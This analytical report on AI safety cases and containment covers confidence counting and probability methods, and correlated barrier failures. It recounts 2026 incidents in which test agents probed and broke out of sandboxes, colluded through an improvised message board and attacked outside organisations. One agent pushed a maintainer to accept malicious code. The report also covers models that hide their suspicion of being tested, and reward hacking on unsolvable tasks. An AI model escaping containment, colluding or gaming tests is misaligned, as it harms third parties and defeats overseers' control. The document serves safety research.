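A safety case that relies on a claim about the model's motives is no less defeasible than one that assumes containment. A developer who has watched M behave well in thousands of runs is in the position of Pollock's observer who has seen only white swans. The Claude models in the July incidents had undergone their safety training and lacked only the additional classifiers and monitoring. In a separate test, UK AISI evaluators deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 access to the live internet, where it took a series of unauthorised actions. Anthropic attributes the conduct in these cases to motivated reasoning and to recklessness in pursuit of a narrow task. It had described both faults in documents about earlier models, so the evidence against relying on good behaviour was already available.

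Better evidence about what causes a tendency would strengthen a safety case. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments that rewarded cheating or could be made to. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems, while the same model before this training and several public Claude models did nothing as severe. A safety case for M could therefore cite the quality of its training environments as well as its behaviour. But evidence of that quality can also be faulty. Anthropic froze changes to its environments for about a month in April 2026 and flagged more than 10 percent of those in use for problems. It later found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

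A model may also behave better when it thinks somebody is testing it. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Claude Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29 percent of behavioural-test transcripts without writing this down, according to interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings. The model might have behaved the same way without this suspicion, but its good behaviour in those transcripts is weaker evidence of how it would act after a real escape.

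The consequences of misbehaviour still depend on barriers. If M goes wrong once in 10,000 runs, the harm in that run depends on what M can reach, which credentials it can find and how soon staff can shut it down. Bowman's worry about rare lapses therefore supports containment as well as limiting the alignment argument. Delaney and colleagues accept this, and ask developers for evidence on means, motive and opportunity together. The defensible version of the view is that the failure of any single barrier should not invalidate the whole safety case.

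### Risk reports instead of safety cases

Bowman's team called its document a risk report because, in other industries, "safety case" implies rigorous methods and decades of failure statistics, which AI developers do not have. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, thinks that writing a safety case damages researchers' judgement because it requires them to argue that a model is safe. He also doubts that companies could produce convincing cases for very powerful models within a few years, or that they would slow down voluntarily if they could not. If development will continue either way, he would rather have researchers collect clear evidence of danger than devise tests that matter only when the result is reassuring.

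The first part of this criticism repeats Haddon-Cave's complaint about the Nimrod, and the search for defeaters partly answers it. Joshua Clymer, who led work on the 2024 safety-case framework, also thinks that working on safety cases has improved his understanding, for example by making him consider faults too rare to show up in evaluations. But he agrees that risk reports are the better format for now, because safety cases take more work and would restrict development in ways that are politically harder to achieve. Delaney and colleagues want each risk report to contain a safety case and the strongest counterarguments to its conclusion.

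A risk report can record that the danger has increased even when the company decides to carry on, as Anthropic did when it raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low". A safety case whose top claim is "acceptably safe" would not have changed until the risk crossed the threshold. Calling the document a risk report does not remove the incentive that worries Greenblatt, because the company still writes it, chooses the pathways and decides what level of risk to accept. Outside reviewers such as METR protect against wishful thinking better than a change of title does.

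### Keeping a model inside the company

Withholding a model because its developer doubts its safety can look like the most cautious form of containment. In August 2026, Axios reported that Anthropic did not plan to release "Model 2", an internal model that appeared more powerful than Mythos, its leading model. The company was not slowing development broadly. Mowshowitz suggests that Model 2 may be specialised for internal work, or that Anthropic may think releasing it would be too dangerous or would likely speed up other developers.

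A model kept internal can still cause harm. Delaney and colleagues point out that internal models may have access to training systems, security controls and their own weights, often with fewer safety filters than public models and little outside scrutiny. The OpenAI model that contributed most to the July incident was a research prototype that the company never intended to release. Keeping M internal would protect the public from misuse by customers, but the developer would still need an argument about what M could do from inside the company.

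## How much confidence answered doubts can give

Somebody has to decide that the argument is good enough to start the test, whether M's developer relies on barriers, a proof or M's good behaviour. Suppose the engineers have answered most of the doubts about A1, the claim that the environment is closed, and a manager asks how confident they now are. Goodenough and colleagues would have them report how many of the known doubts they have eliminated. Barrett and colleagues, in their 2025 study of AI safety cases, tried to calculate the probability that a claim is true. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, a 2016 report for NASA, Graydon and Holloway reviewed twelve ways of producing such figures and concluded that the techniques needed further validation before anyone used them to decide whether a critical system should go into service.

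Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view. People also disagree about whether answering a doubt leaves engineers more confident than they were before anyone raised it, or only returns them to their earlier level of confidence.

### Counting doubts

Goodenough and colleagues write confidence in a claim as *i*|*n*, read as "*i* out of *n*", where *n* is the number of reasons engineers have identified to doubt the claim and *i* is the number they have eliminated. They call this a Baconian probability, after Francis Bacon, though it is neither a fraction nor a probability in the ordinary sense. An ordinary probability of zero means that the claim is false, whereas a score of 0|6 means only that nobody has yet eliminated any of the six doubts, and the claim may well be true. A claim with a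 score of 6|6 may also be false.

One example is the claim that the keypad markings on a medical device are unambiguous. The claim faces six doubts, and the engineers have eliminated four, including the possibility that reviewers looked at an out-of-date design. The other two are that the log may show no user errors only because the people in the trial were unusual, or because they used the device in unusual conditions. The score is therefore 4|6.

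The engineers had answered five of the ten doubts in the table for A1, so A1 scores 5|10. One of the answered doubts was that someone had set a firewall rule wrongly. If there are five rules and the engineers list each one separately, A1 scores 9|14 on the same evidence. Graydon (2016), in *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, cites a published example in which two ways of listing the doubts gave 1|2 and 3|4 for the same claim. Goodenough and colleagues sensibly advise readers to concentrate on the doubts that remain, and in that example one remains either way. But people can split the remaining doubts too. For example, the doubt about M's hacking skill could become three, about the firewall, the hypervisor and the kernel.

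Doubts also differ in weight. A score of 9|10 might mean that the engineers have yet to check one spare cable, or that they do not know whether M is a better hacker than anyone who tested the barriers. The method's proponents reply that engineers would not list trivial doubts. But serious doubts would still differ in weight, and the reply relies on the engineers' restraint. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that "confidence-inflating" defeaters often undermine the evaluation of safety cases, and recommends recording how severe each doubt is and, if it was dismissed, why.

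The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen, who formalised Bacon's idea, avoided these problems by using the numbers only as ranks. He illustrated this with Karl von Frisch's experiments on whether bees can tell colours apart. Researchers in a field order their tests, starting with the circumstance most likely to refute a hypothesis, and each later test repeats the earlier variations and adds another. A hypothesis that passes the fourth test has therefore survived everything in the first three. It has better support than one that passed only three, but not by any measurable amount, and repeating a test cannot raise its rank. Doubts about a safety case have no such order. Graydon recommends giving the count a different name and making clear that its validity needs careful study. Two versions of M's environment can still be compared safely if the engineers of one have answered every doubt that the engineers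 of the other have, and at least one more.

### Confidence as a probability

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, treat confidence in a claim as an assessor's own estimate of the probability that it is true. They point out that both words and numbers can mislead. Decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" in different ways before the Bay of Pigs invasion. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates while engineers worried about how the shuttle's seals would behave in the cold.

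One use of such a figure is to show how much a safety claim depends on the argument being right. Bloomfield and Rushby give the formula

R = P × R₁ + (1 − P) × R₂

where P is confidence in the argument, R₁ is the risk if the argument is correct and R₂ is the risk without it. Suppose M's safety case puts the chance of serious outside harm at 1 in 10,000, the developer is 95 percent confident in the case, and the chance would be 1 in 10 if the case were wrong. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.1, or about 1 in 200. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong, so refining the estimate of 1 in 10,000 would make almost no difference.

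### Seven parts at 99.3 percent

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in a small piece of a safety case about cyber misuse. Its claim was that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims supported it: monitoring would detect the attack within a day, staff would revise the safety case within five days, and the model would go offline within one more day. Each sub-claim had its own evidence and side-claim. A further side-claim was that the three steps would follow one another without delay. The team assigned illustrative probabilities to these seven parts.

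They combined the parts in two ways. The *product* method multiplies the confidences, which is correct if the parts are independent. The *sum-of-doubts* method subtracts the total doubt from 1, where each part's doubt is 1 minus its confidence. This gives a minimum confidence that holds however the parts depend on each other. With their side-claims included, the three sub-claims had confidences of 48, 81 and 56 percent. Their product is about 22 percent, before allowing for any delay between the steps. Their doubts add up to 115 percent, so the minimum is zero.

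The team then asked how confident they would have to be in each part to reach 95 percent overall. If *p* is the confidence in each of the seven parts:

- Product: p⁷ = 0.95, so p = 0.95^(1/7) ≈ 0.9927
- Sum of doubts: 7 × (1 − p) = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05/7 ≈ 0.9929

Either way, each part needs about 99.3 percent confidence. The team thought this would be extremely hard to reach, especially for forecasts such as whether executives would shut down a valuable model. A case with seventy parts would need about 99.93 percent confidence in each.

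Both methods penalise thoroughness, because every extra claim lowers the total, even if the longer argument is simply more careful. Bloomfield and Rushby, who had proposed them, no longer recommend either for general use. They now choose the calculation according to how the sub-claims support the main claim. Applied to three sub-claims with confidences of 90, 85 and 80 percent, their rules give very different results:

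| Relationship between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the main claim |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown, so assume the worst | Sum of doubts | 55% |
| All necessary, and independent | Product | 61.2% |
| Each builds on the one before | Product of confidences that assume the earlier steps succeeded (90%, 89%, 95%) | 76.1% |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50%, 30%, 20%) | Weighted average | 86.5% |
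| All remove the same doubts | Highest of the three | 90% |
| Each removes doubts independently of the others | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 99.7% |

The rule for combining confidence figures can therefore matter more than the figures themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby reworked the seven-day example and found that multiplying was right there, because each step depends on the one before. So the 99.3 percent requirement holds for that argument, but it does not carry over to a claim supported by several independent arguments. For A1, a weighted average would be a serious mistake, because M needs only one open route. If the engineers are 90 percent sure that each of three independent routes is closed, an average would still give 90 percent, but they should be only 73 percent sure that all three are closed.

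### A panel made of one model

Any such calculation needs starting probabilities. Barrett and colleagues tried to obtain them with the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of the panel's answers after each one. They replaced the human experts with 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panel had up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points.

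The team first tried the panel on 100 resolved questions from Metaculus, a public forecasting site, all posted after the model's training data ended. The panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, meaning its probabilities were closer to how often the events happened. The team then asked about eight doubts from the cyber misuse case. The panel gave seven of them a 62 to 73 percent chance of proving correct, including the doubt that developers have reasons not to shut a model down. It gave the eighth, that models would scheme to get around fine-tuning, only a 19 percent chance. Over ten runs, the estimates had standard deviations of 4 to 7 percentage points.

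The results were repeatable, as the team had hoped, but that does not make them accurate. Fifty copies of one model have the same training data and many of the same blind spots, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among fifty independent experts. The final average also gave more weight to copies whose answers changed least between rounds, and a copy can be consistently wrong. The panel's success on Metaculus does not carry over easily, because those questions had definite outcomes to check its answers against, unlike the eight doubts. Newer models are far more capable and can look up recent events, which would remove some of the errors. Copies of a single model would still tend to make the same mistakes, though, and Barrett and colleagues suggest adding human experts.

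### Two barriers with one weakness

Independence matters as much for barriers as for experts. Suppose each of two barriers around M fails once in 100 trials. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same trial once in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01).

Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures have a common cause that defeats both. The common cause then occurs once in 1,000 trials, and each barrier fails for its own reasons in 9 trials out of 1,000. The chance that both fail is approximately

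0.001 + (0.009 × 0.009) = 0.001081

or about 11 times in 10,000. Each barrier is exactly as reliable as before, but the pair is eleven times more likely to fail. A third barrier with the same weakness would hardly help, because the common cause would still defeat all three about ten times in 10,000.

One supplier can easily be the common cause. If it provides both barriers, they may contain the same code, receive the same faulty update or accept the same administrator's password. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar problem with people, using an example in which monitoring, revising the safety case and taking the model offline might all depend on one team and one budget.

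A capable model can be a common cause of failure for barriers that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that M is an exceptional hacker. An exceptional M would defeat each barrier in one trial out of ten, independently, and an ordinary M would never defeat either. Each barrier then has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, as before. But the chance that both fail is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 10 in 10,000, because the same skill makes both barriers more likely to fail. Engineers who multiply the two failure rates get 1 in 10,000, but in doing so they assume they already know how good M is. M can also choose when to attack, and can use what it learns from the outer barrier against the inner one.

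### The case against the numbers

Graydon and Holloway tested the twelve techniques by changing the examples that their inventors had published, and found implausible results for nine. Of the other three, two had no worked example that Graydon and Holloway could reproduce, and one had an example that was not a suitable basis for a counterexample.

In one case, a technique scored how well the evidence supported the claim that engineers had dealt with all 21 of a system's hazards. When Graydon and Holloway made the evidence about one hazard almost worthless, the score fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, because good evidence about the other hazards outweighed it. They then merged nineteen of the hazards into one, without changing the system or what anyone knew about it, and the score dropped to 0.079. Applied to A1, such a technique could let nineteen closed routes outweigh an open one, and the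 result would depend on how the engineers had divided up the list of routes.

They objected that the inventors had mostly offered a single example with a plausible answer, even though decision-makers might trust a figure merely because it looked precise. They did not claim that the underlying theories of probability were wrong. One technique did have some experimental support, from 31 master's students who judged short arguments on a five-point scale. When the students judged the same argument again, their answers typically changed by 0.6 to 1 point.

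Bloomfield and Rushby answer that in Assurance 2.0, reviewers must deal with every defeater before anyone calculates any figures. If the evidence about one route were worthless, A1 would therefore be unsupported, whatever the evidence about the others. According to slides from NCC Group (2024), the purpose of the figures is to explore trade-offs, "not deliver verdict". An engineer might use them to decide whether to spend another week on the firewall or the supplier.

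This is a good answer to the problem of bad evidence hidden among good. It is less convincing on the problem that average confidence depends on how a claim is divided. Graydon and Holloway considered a claim with two sub-claims, at 95 and 50 percent, which average 72.5 percent. Replacing the stronger one with ten smaller claims, each at 95 percent, raises the average to 90.9 percent. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived and say that assessors would have less confidence in each smaller claim. They might, but nobody has shown that assessors would lower their estimates by the right amount. The new method also rests on worked examples, the kind of support that Graydon and Holloway found inadequate.

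### What an answer adds

Barrett and colleagues leave open whether answering a doubt should raise confidence or only restore it. Ordinary probability suggests that it depends on whether the engineers had already allowed for the doubt. Suppose they were 90 percent confident in A1, and 2 of the 10 percentage points of doubt were for the possibility that the supplier had a maintenance link. Ruling out the link raises their confidence to 0.90/0.98, or about 92 percent. If nobody had thought of such a link, discovering the possibility lowers their confidence, and answering it brings them back to about 90 percent at best, because they may have missed other possibilities too.

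The value of an answer depends on the evidence behind it as well. If C is the claim and the engineers obtain evidence E₂ after E₁, their confidence changes by the ratio

P(C | E₁ and E₂) / P(C | E₁) = P(E₂ | C and E₁) / P(E₂ | E₁)

The ratio is close to 1 for a second clean run of the same scanner. An attack by a skilled outside team is more informative. Suppose the engineers are 70 percent confident in A1 and give the team an 80 percent chance of failing overall. Suppose also that the team would certainly fail if A1 were true. If the team does fail, the engineers' confidence in A1 rises to 0.70/0.80, or 87.5 percent.

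A count or a probability properly accounts for unlisted doubts only if somebody adds an allowance for them. Goodenough and colleagues treat *n*|*n* as total confidence, although they accept that people can always find more doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby make the list's completeness a side-claim and multiply by the confidence in it. If M's engineers are 80 percent sure that their list is complete, their calculated confidence in A1 cannot exceed 80 percent, however many doubts they answer. This is much better than one technique that Graydon and Holloway examined, in which cutting confidence in the list of hazards from 99.9 to 0.1 percent reduced confidence in the system's safety only from 90 to 86 percent.

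However, the engineers still need a basis for the 80 percent. Barrett and colleagues faced this difficulty with new types of cyberattack. A developer cannot test for an attack that nobody has imagined, so it relies on monitoring after release, but the monitoring may miss the attack for the same reason. To accept the remaining doubt, the developer has to estimate the risk from something it cannot describe. Barrett and colleagues suggest putting more emphasis on resilience. M's engineers can limit the harm from an escape without knowing how it would happen.

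### A record of accepted claims

Graydon and Holloway propose research that could show whether a measure of confidence works. Different people applying it to the same argument should get similar results, and it should give similar results for different but acceptable arguments about the same system. Most importantly, systems with higher scores should have fewer accidents. A developer could start testing the first of these now by giving the file on A1 to several separate teams and comparing their figures.

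Testing whether the scores predict failures would require a record of accepted containment claims. Each entry would give the exact claim, the configuration, the claim window, the doubts on file and the stated confidence, all written down before the test began, and later whether the barriers held. If developers had accepted 200 claims at 95 percent confidence, about ten should have failed. Forty failures would mean they had been far too confident. However, 200 claims would be too few to check a figure of 99.9 percent.

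The record should also show whether each failure came from a doubt the engineers had answered, one they had accepted, or one nobody had listed. If most came from unlisted doubts, developers would do better to limit the damage from an escape than to keep working through their lists. If claims with more answered doubts failed less often in comparable tests, that would be the first good evidence that answering doubts makes a containment claim more likely to be true.

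Such a record would be hard to keep accurately. Safety arguments are usually confidential, and a company would count an escape it never noticed as successful containment. An outside body would therefore need access to the network logs as well as the companies' reports, and would have to check a sample of the tests in which nothing appeared to go wrong.

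## What the containment failures of 2026 show

Between 20 and 28 July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and UK AISI each found that models they were testing had taken unauthorised action against real people or organisations. A public record of accepted containment claims would have shown several failures that needed explaining, and people who have studied these failures disagree about the cause.

Some blame the failures on configuration. They think somebody left a route open or ignored a warning, and that the barriers would have held if people had set them up and run them properly. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* takes this view of Anthropic's cases, stating that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out". Others think that models have become too capable for the barriers around them. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026)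 reports researchers' view that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents improve.

If configuration is to blame, the engineers at M's developer can make A1 much safer by checking the environment more carefully. If capability is to blame, a careful check would still not rule out the possibility they found hardest to dismiss, that M can find weaknesses nobody else can.

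### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but agents could install software through a shared internal service that had some internet access. OpenAI also meant to isolate agents working on separate tasks from each other. It therefore assumed that agents could not reach the internet or communicate with each other. According to OpenAI's technical report, the controls balanced security against usefulness, given the threat as the company then understood it.

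Both assumptions had failed by late May. In July, the agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

| Date (2026) | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw disallowed internet access, and an agent using an improvised message board | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the July incident |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to an evaluation whose agents were using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
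| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that somebody had taken administrator-level control of the shared service | OpenAI took the service offline and rebuilt it with tighter limits |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity evaluations resumed | OpenAI relied on the repaired service |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | OpenAI did not detect this at the time |
| 11–13 July | Agents breached parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face stopped the activity and disclosed it on 16 July |
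| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated and began stopping the evaluation |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents with the breach | It told Hugging Face and blocked the evaluation from running |

In a safety case, the internet access that staff saw in May would have been a rebutting defeater, and under Assurance 2.0 the claim of isolation would immediately have become unsupported. The June alert rebutted the other assumption, since responders could see that agents were communicating. The compromise they found in July gave them strong reason to doubt any argument that relied on the shared service.

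People saw all three signals and investigated twice. But OpenAI's account identifies nobody who was responsible for the claim that the agents were isolated and could have withdrawn it. The on-call staff in June had to decide whether to stop one run, and the responders in July had to restore a broken service. OpenAI observes that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, which may be why each group dealt with its own part of the problem.

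The July repair shows how easily people can reinstate an assumption without enough evidence. OpenAI removed the causes it knew about, but the claim was that agents could not get out by any route. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed, which might have suggested that the repair had worked. But agents were on the internet again less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online.

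The missed signals may also have made the later breach more likely. During the weeks when the first message board and the internet access were available, OpenAI was training the model that later restarted the board. Its later review found that in one of the training runs behind that model, agents probed their surroundings more often as the run went on. Some of this probing earned rewards, which would have encouraged more of it. OpenAI has not measured how much this contributed to the breach, but a containment failure during training can evidently also teach a model to look for ways out in the future.

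### Where OpenAI's accounts differ

OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter summary on 26 August. The technical report includes the June alert and the advice not to stop the run. The summary's timeline omits both, going from 26 June to the outage on 4 July. The summary says that a team noticed the messages and the internet access in late May, but that the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or see its significance. According to the technical report, security responders had connected the message board with an evaluation eight days before 5 July, which makes the failure harder to excuse as a simple lack of information. Someone who read only the summary could conclude that the information had stayed with one team.

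OpenAI also changed its explanation of what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI (2026) first reported, on 21 July, that the agents had obtained test solutions from Hugging Face's production database. By August it had found that most of the agents already had the answers. They continued because they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found the answers. The program did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

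Independent evidence supports the later explanation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) still treats as disputed whether the breach reached an answer key. It adds that we cannot infer how often such incidents happen from a single case in which OpenAI had deliberately relaxed the safeguards.

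Wijk and two colleagues worked at OpenAI for a total of six days and focused on the period from 7 to 13 July. They did not examine the signals from May or OpenAI's response, so the evidence about who knew what, and when, comes from OpenAI itself.

### Tasks that nobody had solved

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the evaluation's 898 tasks. These made up 22 percent of the evaluation but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

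The evaluation's developers had already warned that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI had not intended to set impossible tasks, but it let some agents do a very large amount of reasoning on them. The agents rarely gave up, and the longer they worked, the more likely they were to test the sandbox's limits and find the message board.

Wijk and colleagues report that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, of which about 1,200 used the message board and about 700 took part in the attack. Because most agents never joined in, and a task may be unsolved without being impossible, these figures do not show that an impossible task will usually lead a model to misbehave. But a developer who wants to know how hard a model will try to get past its barriers should ask whether the task has a permitted solution, since examining only the firewall would not reveal this.

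### Anthropic's evaluations

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access. The company found three incidents, involving six runs and three outside organisations. In the most serious incident, a model got into a database containing several hundred rows of production data.

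All three incidents happened in environments built by Irregular, an outside company that helps Anthropic test its models. Anthropic told the models in its prompts that they had no internet access, but the machines were connected. Anthropic attributes this to a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the open connection. One of the doubts about A1 is that the supplier might understand "closed" differently from the developer, which is close to what happened.

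In all four runs involving Claude Opus 4.7, the model eventually wrote in its reasoning, in plain English, that the system it was attacking was real. Each statement was a rebutting defeater, but nobody read them in time. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything either. Anthropic's staff acted quickly once they looked. They began the review on 23 July, stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day, and notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July.

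Six runs in 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500, but many of the 141,006 may have had no working connection. To calculate how often models attack when they have a way out, Anthropic would have to count only the runs with a working connection.

The July review had also missed a set of transcripts. In August, while collecting material for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This brought the total to seven runs. The problem had therefore gone unnoticed for about six months before the review. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

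### A revised diagnosis

Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It argued that its prompts had given the models some reason to think the systems they reached were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real.

In September, Anthropic withdrew much of this defence, which had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their beliefs. When researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 partway through its run and made it clearer that the internet was real, the model behaved much as before, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The newest model may have stopped by luck, since it carried on attacking in most reruns.

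Anthropic also built a simulated exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time, compared with about 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both rates are high, but Anthropic is unsure how well they predict behaviour outside a simulation. The comparison shows that newer models do not always behave worse.

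The revised diagnosis changes the explanation of what the models did once they had a connection, but not of how they got one. Anthropic still believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. It had put this more bluntly in its August post on security, writing that the models "had no need to 'hack out' of anything".

These findings are Anthropic's own. It has agreed to give METR transcripts and access to staff for an independent investigation, initially lasting eight weeks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that METR has begun to receive employee-like access and will publish its risk assessments. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, is based only on the company's August risk report, so it cannot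 confirm or refute Anthropic's account of the incidents.

### A test with the internet switched on

UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute gave its agents internet access to let them download tools and to measure what they could do under the conditions a skilled human attacker would have. The institute had also switched off the developers' misuse filters.

UK AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and pressured its maintainer, who refused. The institute has found no resulting harm, but it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance prevented a worse outcome.

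The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, a much faster response than OpenAI's. However, the activity had been going on for up to three days, and nobody had set up live monitoring of the evaluation.

No agent escaped from the sandbox that protected UK AISI's own systems, but none tried to, so this is only weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. Agents that already had internet access had less reason to attack it.

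UK AISI had judged open internet access to be an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". It had relied on the expectation that agents would use the internet for the task and leave other people alone.

### When the assumptions became false

In each case, a model under test acted on an outside party's computer or tried to. The cases differ in what people had assumed and in when that assumption stopped being true.

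| Case | Containment assumption | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Irregular | The environment has no internet access | False from the start | The connection was open before the models began |
| OpenAI, up to late May | Agents cannot reach the internet through the shared service | Became false | An attempt on 8 May failed, but agents had succeeded by 26 May |
| OpenAI, from 7 July | The repaired service will keep agents in | Probably false from the start | The agents defeated it within about a day of the restart |
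| UK AISI, internet | None | Never made | The institute had chosen to allow access |

How to classify OpenAI's first failure depends on the wording of the claim. The claim that no route existed was always false, because the weakness in the shared service was there before any agent found it. The claim that these agents could not use such a route became false only when they learned how. A safety case needs the second kind of claim, because almost any environment contains some undiscovered flaw. But a claim about what particular agents can do may become false even if the environment stays the same.

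Each type of failure calls for a different check. A test connection before the first run would have exposed Anthropic's false assumption, but it would not have helped OpenAI, whose sandboxes did lack a direct connection. OpenAI needed someone to keep checking whether its assumption was still true and to act when it wasn't. UK AISI had made no containment assumption about the internet, so it needed to reconsider whether the evaluation was safe without one.

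### Configuration or capability

Anthropic's incidents are the best evidence that configuration was to blame. The connection was open, and the models mostly used basic techniques once they were online. The earliest incident involved a version of Opus 4.6, so a model less capable than the summer's best was able to do damage. After the incidents, Anthropic also checked recent evaluations in its own sandboxes. It found various configuration mistakes that models had exploited, but no case in which a model had broken through the sandbox to reach off-limits resources outside it.

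The same explanation accounts for much of what happened at OpenAI. The company had 46 days between the first sightings of disallowed access and the start of the breach at Hugging Face. On 20 July it blocked the sandboxes from using the shared service and initially denied them all outbound access. If it had done this in May, the agents could not have left by the route they used in July. OpenAI also believes that its present monitoring of agents' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved the monitoring after learning what to look for. An alert also might not have prevented the breach, because the staff who responded to one in June let the run continue.

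People who blame capability can point to what happened after the repair. OpenAI's security staff knew that the shared service had been compromised, fixed the weaknesses they had found and restricted what agents could ask it to do. The agents then got through using a weakness nobody had known about. This is hard to call carelessness in the ordinary sense. One can describe any escape afterwards as a configuration mistake, but the description is of little use if competent people could not have found the mistake first.

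The agents could also do more together than separately. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to obtain information for the others. OpenAI had tested many supposedly separate agents and unintentionally created a much more capable attacker. M's engineers listed a similar doubt about A1, and these findings are good evidence that they were right to take it seriously.

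UK AISI's test gives the capability explanation more limited support. The institute had accepted internet access for earlier generations of models, and by July mainly the models had changed. But the test doesn't show whether models can defeat a barrier against internet access, because there wasn't one. People who describe the cases at all three organisations as models "escaping" overstate the evidence for capability.

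Capability and configuration also interact. People will keep making mistakes when they set up complicated systems. A weak model will miss most of these mistakes but a stronger one will find more, so an organisation can suffer more containment failures without becoming more careless. This interaction fits OpenAI's case better than either explanation alone. The agents were skilled enough to get past the barrier, and OpenAI's arrangements gave them a service to attack, a reason to keep trying and several weeks to do it. For Anthropic's incidents, configuration still better explains how the models reached the internet, and the models' own faults explain much of what they did there.

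Unsolvable tasks also complicate the argument. In two of Anthropic's first three incidents, the model had trouble reaching its intended target and looked elsewhere. Some of UK AISI's prompts wrongly led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. These were mistakes in the test setup, not the barriers, and a developer could correct them all without making the environment harder to escape. They don't explain all the misbehavior, since some of UK AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed.

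### Evidence that would separate the explanations

A direct comparison would vary the model and the environment separately. Researchers could rebuild OpenAI's environment as it was in May, surround it with a simulated internet and a second, physically disconnected barrier, and run older and newer models in it. They could then repeat the test in an environment that meets the standards of good practice as of May. People who had not seen the incident reports should define those standards, because otherwise the corrected environment would simply contain the fixes that OpenAI discovered later.

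If older models also got out of the original environment, configuration would be the better explanation. If only the newer models got out, and they also got out of the corrected environment, that would be strong evidence for capability. If only the newer models got out of the original environment and none got out of the corrected one, good configuration would still be enough, but developers would have much less room for error than before. The researchers should also run some agents alone and others together, with solvable and unsolvable tasks, because both factors seem to have mattered in July.

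Existing data could answer part of the question sooner. In UK AISI's test, unauthorised actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21 percent) and 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol (3 percent). Both models had the same kind of internet access, so access alone cannot explain the difference. But the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from a single line of activity. UK AISI could publish separate results for the agents that found nothing left by another agent.

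Anthropic could report how many of its runs had a working connection, and how many of the models noticed it and did nothing. OpenAI could report how often agents attacked the shared service without success, and whether the success rate rose from one model to the next. If the success rate rose while the number of attempts stayed steady, that would suggest the agents were becoming more skilled, whereas a sudden change after the network was altered would suggest that staff had made a mistake.

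An outside investigator would still have to examine the decisions people made between late May and 7 July. Wijk and colleagues had no remit to do this, and experiments on models cannot show why an alert in June did not stop the run. If the on-call staff knew that the evaluation depended on isolation and still let it continue, OpenAI's problem was judgement. If nobody had told them, even a perfectly accurate monitor would have warned people who did not know which claim the warning defeated.

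## How capability gains undercut containment evidence

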